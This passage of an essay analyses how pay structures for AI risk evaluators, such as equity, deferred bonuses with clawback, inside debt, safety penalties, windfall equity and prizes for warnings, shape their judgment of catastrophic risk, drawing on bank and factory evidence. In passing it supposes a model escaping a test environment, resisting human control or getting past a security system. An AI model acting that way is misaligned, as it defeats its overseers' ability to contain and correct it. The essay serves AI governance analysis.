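An evaluator who is paid $1.7 million a year in cash would lose a lot of money if she lost her job. Suppose she would earn $300,000 a year at a nonprofit, and that a harsh report raises her chance of losing her job three years early by ten percentage points. Losing the job would cost her $4.2 million, so the report costs her $420,000 on average. If she held $12 million in shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $1.2 million, about three times as much. The company could remove most of the cost of losing her job by guaranteeing her three years' pay unless she commits misconduct.

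No contract can protect her standing with the few companies that might hire her next. Her friends at work still own shares, and she will have to face them if her judgment leads to a delay that lowers the share price. If ten of them hold $12 million each, a 10% drop costs them $12 million in total.

Shares she has already promised to charity would also give her a reason to care about their price. Selling them early and spreading the money across other investments would mostly solve this. *Most donors get risk wrong* recommends that donors reduce the risk in the wealth that funds their giving, and cites holders of AI equity as people who keep that wealth in a single stock. It recommends this to protect the donations, but the same sale would also make the donor more independent.

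### Pay that depends on what happens later

Other proposals make part of an evaluator's pay depend on later events. A payment or penalty can affect her judgment of a terminal catastrophe only if it could arrive before the catastrophe. The table applies this test to each proposal. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

| Proposal | What decides the payment | Can it work before a terminal catastrophe? |
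|---|---|---|
| Immediate cash | Doing the job | Yes, by removing a reason to approve |
| Deferred pay with clawback | Whether losses or misconduct come to light | Only if something survivable goes wrong first |
| Pay in company debt | Whether the company can repay it | Slightly, if the company can repay without winning the race |
| Penalties for missed safety conditions | An inspection before release | Yes |
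| Bonuses for few incidents | The number of recorded incidents | Yes, but staff can also earn them by hiding incidents |
| Bonuses for reporting near misses | The reports themselves | Yes |
| Equity that pays only if AI turns out safe | A verdict years later | Only if it pays out whichever company succeeds |
| Prizes for confirmed warnings | A test or a disaster | Only if a test can confirm the warning |

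### Deferral and clawback in banks

After the 2008 crisis, regulators in many countries made banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses. A bank can cancel a deferred bonus if losses or misconduct come to light. Regulators call this malus, and use "clawback" only for recovering money the bank has already paid.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, set out the current rules in *Remuneration Reform* (2025). Banks must defer 40% of a material risk taker's bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. For a £1 million bonus, this comes to £468,000. At least half of the bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. The longest deferral period used to be seven years, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The PRA accepted a shorter period partly because banks had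 discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within four years, though less than half within three.

The evidence that such rules make banks safer is encouraging but thin. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied Britain's first pay code, introduced in 2010. After 2010, both banks and other companies posed more danger to the wider financial system and were more exposed to it, but the increase was smaller at banks. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. Regulators changed many other rules for banks after the crisis, so the pay code may be only part of the reason that risk rose less at banks.

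Banks can also adjust pay to soften the effect of a rule. In 2016 British regulators lengthened the bonus deferral period for some senior bankers but not others. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) found that total pay then rose more for the affected bankers. Banks had been deferring slightly more of these bankers' bonuses than the law required, and they cut this extra amount by almost half. Sakalauskaite and Harris caution that promotions and other new rules could explain some of the rise in pay.

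Britain also capped bonuses as a proportion of salary until October 2023. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that top managers' pay then rose by about 17% relative to that of their counterparts in the European Union, where the cap remained. British banks borrowed more and became more sensitive to swings in the whole market, but their risk of rare, extreme losses did not rise significantly. The study suggests that strict banking rules may have contained this risk. AI companies have no comparable rules, so a change in pay might have a larger effect there.

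A clawback can take years to enforce even when everyone survives. Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, collapsed in March 2023. That May, the finance ministry ordered cuts to the outstanding bonuses of about 1,000 managers. The executive board lost all of theirs, the next level down lost half, and the level below that lost a quarter. Twelve managers sued. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for them because the law allowed only temporary cuts, according to its *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025). The court added that nobody had shown that any of the twelve had endangered the bank. The Federal Supreme Court sided with the ministry in October 2026, more than three years after the collapse, according to finews' *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026).

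No one could enforce a clawback after human extinction. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a survivable disaster and a 1% chance of extinction, and the company can recover $5 million from the researcher if the release goes wrong. The clawback's expected cost to her is $50,000, all of it from the survivable disaster. If the whole 2% were a risk of extinction, the expected cost would be zero, however large the clawback was.

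Extending shareholders' liability has the same limitation. Before the 1930s, the owners of many American banks could lose more than their shares if the bank failed. Suppose a similar law doubled the most that Anthropic's owners could lose, from $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The $10 billion precaution in the earlier example would then be worth $3.2 billion to them instead of $1.6 billion. They would still have a financial reason to refuse it, and nobody could collect the extra money after an extinction.

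### Pay in company debt

An employee can also hold a claim that resembles a loan to her employer, such as a company pension or deferred cash. Economists call this inside debt, a term that *Better Safe than Sorry* credits to Jensen and Meckling (1976). The claim pays a fixed amount if the company stays solvent. If the company goes bankrupt, the employee ranks with other unsecured creditors, as *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016) explains.

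Suppose a company worth $100 billion owes $60 billion. A safe strategy leaves its value unchanged. A risky one has an equal chance of raising the value to $150 billion or cutting it to $20 billion, which averages $85 billion. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the debt, so the safe strategy is worth $40 billion to them and the risky one an average of $45 billion. Lenders get $60 billion from the safe strategy and an average of $40 billion from the risky one. A manager with 1% of the shares gains an average of $50 million from the risky strategy. If she also holds more than 0.25% of the debt, she loses more on average as a lender than she gains as a shareholder, and chooses the safe strategy.

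*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) shows why giving managers company debt can work better than giving them a bonus for staying solvent. The bonus is lost in bankruptcy however much value remains, whereas managers who hold debt recover more if they limit the damage. The paper also finds that managers should usually hold a larger proportion of the company's shares than of its debt, because shares encourage effort. Edmans and Liu's 2010 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also titled *Inside Debt*, notes that many American chief executives already held substantial inside debt, in some cases more than their equity. Researchers had missed this because companies did not have to disclose it fully until 2007.

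Banks whose chief executives had more inside debt did better in the financial crisis. Bennett, Güntay and Ünal (2012) studied 371 American bank holding companies in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*. Those whose chiefs held more inside debt relative to equity in 2006 had a lower risk of default at the end of 2008. An earlier version of *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* also links top officers' inside debt to smaller losses in market value and less extreme risk. But cautious banks may prefer to pay in pensions. Bennett and colleagues found that supervisors already gave better ratings in 2006 to the banks with more inside debt, which suggests these banks were better run before the crisis.

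Credit Suisse tried a stronger version from 2014, giving senior staff awards that imitated its riskiest bonds, which the bank could write down to zero if it got into trouble, according to Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse staff prepare to sue regulator Finma over lost AT1 bonuses*. The awards typically made up 10–15% of a manager's bonus, and more than 5,000 people received them in 2021, according to Today in the Markets. The bank failed anyway, though one failure can't show that the awards had no effect. The Swiss regulator wiped out the awards along with the bonds. A court overturned the write-down of the bonds in October 2025, as Martino, Perotti and Vos report in *The Swiss Job Undone*. The case was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

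Debt is as worthless as shares after an extinction, but it does not reward a spectacular success. If the researcher's company could repay her whether or not it won the market, she would be paid the same under either plan if the world survived, and the slow plan would be slightly better for her. But a company that loses the race might go bankrupt. If creditors got nothing in that case and she counted only her debt claim, then with the chances in the worked model, she should choose the slow plan only if a losing company would repay its debts at least 95% of the time. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are so large that its creditors could hardly be that confident of repayment if it lost.

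Deferred cash creates the same problem, because it is also a debt the company owes. A company could defer an evaluator's pay without giving her a stake in its survival by putting the money in an independent account.

### Penalties that arrive in time

The company could take money from such an account while everyone is still alive. Suppose its rules require a two-week test before release, and the researcher would gain $1.2 million if the company skipped it. If inspectors check half of all releases, a penalty of more than $2.4 million would make her expected loss from skipping the test larger than her gain. The inspectors would only need to show that nobody ran the test, not that the model would have caused a catastrophe. Deferred pay can therefore discourage risks of extinction if it depends on following the rules beforehand, but not if it depends on the disaster itself.

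This protection depends on how good the conditions are. A company that writes its own conditions can make them easy to meet, and a dangerous model may pass every test anyone has thought of. Outside evaluators could check both the conditions and whether staff have met them.

Penalties for near misses are riskier, because the people who know about a near miss are often the ones who would pay. A company that fined a team whenever its model escaped from a test environment would give the team a reason to call the escape a software fault. The company would do better to reward people who report near misses and fine people who conceal them.

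### What safety bonuses did in factories

Factories have long used both approaches. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes bonuses for low injury rates from bonuses for safe behaviour, such as reporting near misses. It estimates that 22% of American manufacturers used the first kind in 2010 and 14% used the second.

BP's refinery in Texas City tied bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting hazards. The case shows that a workplace can reward low injury rates while its staff are afraid to discuss danger, though not that the bonuses caused the silence or the explosion.

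Many experts told the GAO that bonuses for low injury rates discourage reporting. Only two of the studies it reviewed had tested this, and neither found an effect. One of them relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is somewhat stronger. In an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for injuries, while other incentives made little detectable difference.

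A bonus for low incident numbers could do more harm at an AI company than at a workplace where the incidents are injuries. An injured worker may need a doctor, so other people may find out, but a tester may be the only person who ever notices a worrying line in a test log. Suppose each member of a ten-person team gets $50,000 if the year passes without a serious incident. A tester who reports one loses $50,000 and costs her colleagues another $450,000.

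The number of incidents may also have little to do with the danger of a catastrophe. A refinery can prevent falls and cuts without becoming less likely to explode. An AI company could halve the number of harmful answers its model gives without learning whether a stronger model would resist human control. Paying for reports of near misses avoids the incentive to hide them, but it may produce many trivial reports. Someone without a stake in the release would then have to judge which are serious.

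### Equity that pays only if AI turns out safe

A commenter on the 2024 proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought enormous benefits to the world. Ordinary shares already pay nothing after an extinction, so this condition would make a difference only for survivable disasters that left the company profitable. If the windfall depends on the researcher's own company succeeding, it favours the fast plan just as her existing shares do.

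The result changes if the windfall pays out no matter which company succeeds. Suppose some company will build beneficial AI unless there is a catastrophe. The researcher would then have a 95% chance of collecting under the slow plan and a 94% chance under the fast one, so she would have no reason to race. Her employer might be reluctant to pay for a rival's success, but several companies could jointly finance a fund to pay the windfall.

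Someone would still have to decide when AI had turned out to be safe. Five years might be too early to tell, and a payment delayed for thirty years would mean little to an employee with a mortgage. In the loan-officer experiment, deferring pay weakened even strong incentives. A windfall would also give the researcher a reason to hope that AI will go well, and hope can distort her estimate of the risk even when she has no reason to hurry.

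### Prizes for warnings

Another commenter asked why companies should pay evaluators upfront. Evaluators could instead work for nothing and collect a huge prize if good evidence later confirmed a warning. Others replied that this would exclude anyone who needed a salary to live on, that evaluators who ran short of money would be easy to influence, and that someone working for nothing might be getting paid in another way.

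The prize would have to be very large. If one evaluator in twenty won it each year, the prize would have to be $30 million to match an average of $1.5 million in equity. A prize of that size would also encourage weak warnings, since even a 1% chance of confirmation would be worth $300,000. A smaller prize on top of a cash salary would reduce both problems.

Prizes are also hard to award for warnings of extinction. If the company listens, the catastrophe doesn't happen and the warning may never be confirmed. If the company ignores a correct warning, nobody is left to award the prize. Prizes can therefore work only for claims that a test can settle safely, such as a claim that a model can get past a particular security system. An independent laboratory could repeat that test and pay the evaluator within weeks, but it could not do this for a warning that some future model will escape human control.

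### What companies have adopted

No leading AI company has announced that it pays its own risk evaluators only in cash. None appears to have introduced debt-like pay for them, equity that depends on safe outcomes across the industry, or prizes for confirmed warnings. A commenter on the 2024 post cited job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that safety staff received equity like other employees. The closest existing practice is METR's refusal to accept payment for its evaluations, but METR's evaluators are not employees of the AI companies.

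The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Companies that sign it promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists as one sign of such a culture that a company sets incentives and gives risk-assessment staff enough independence to "encourage an unbiased assessment" of the danger. It also defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company.

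Signing the code is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code does not mention cash or equity. Incentives are only one of its seven examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company could point to an anonymous staff survey or a well-used reporting channel and keep paying its evaluators in shares.
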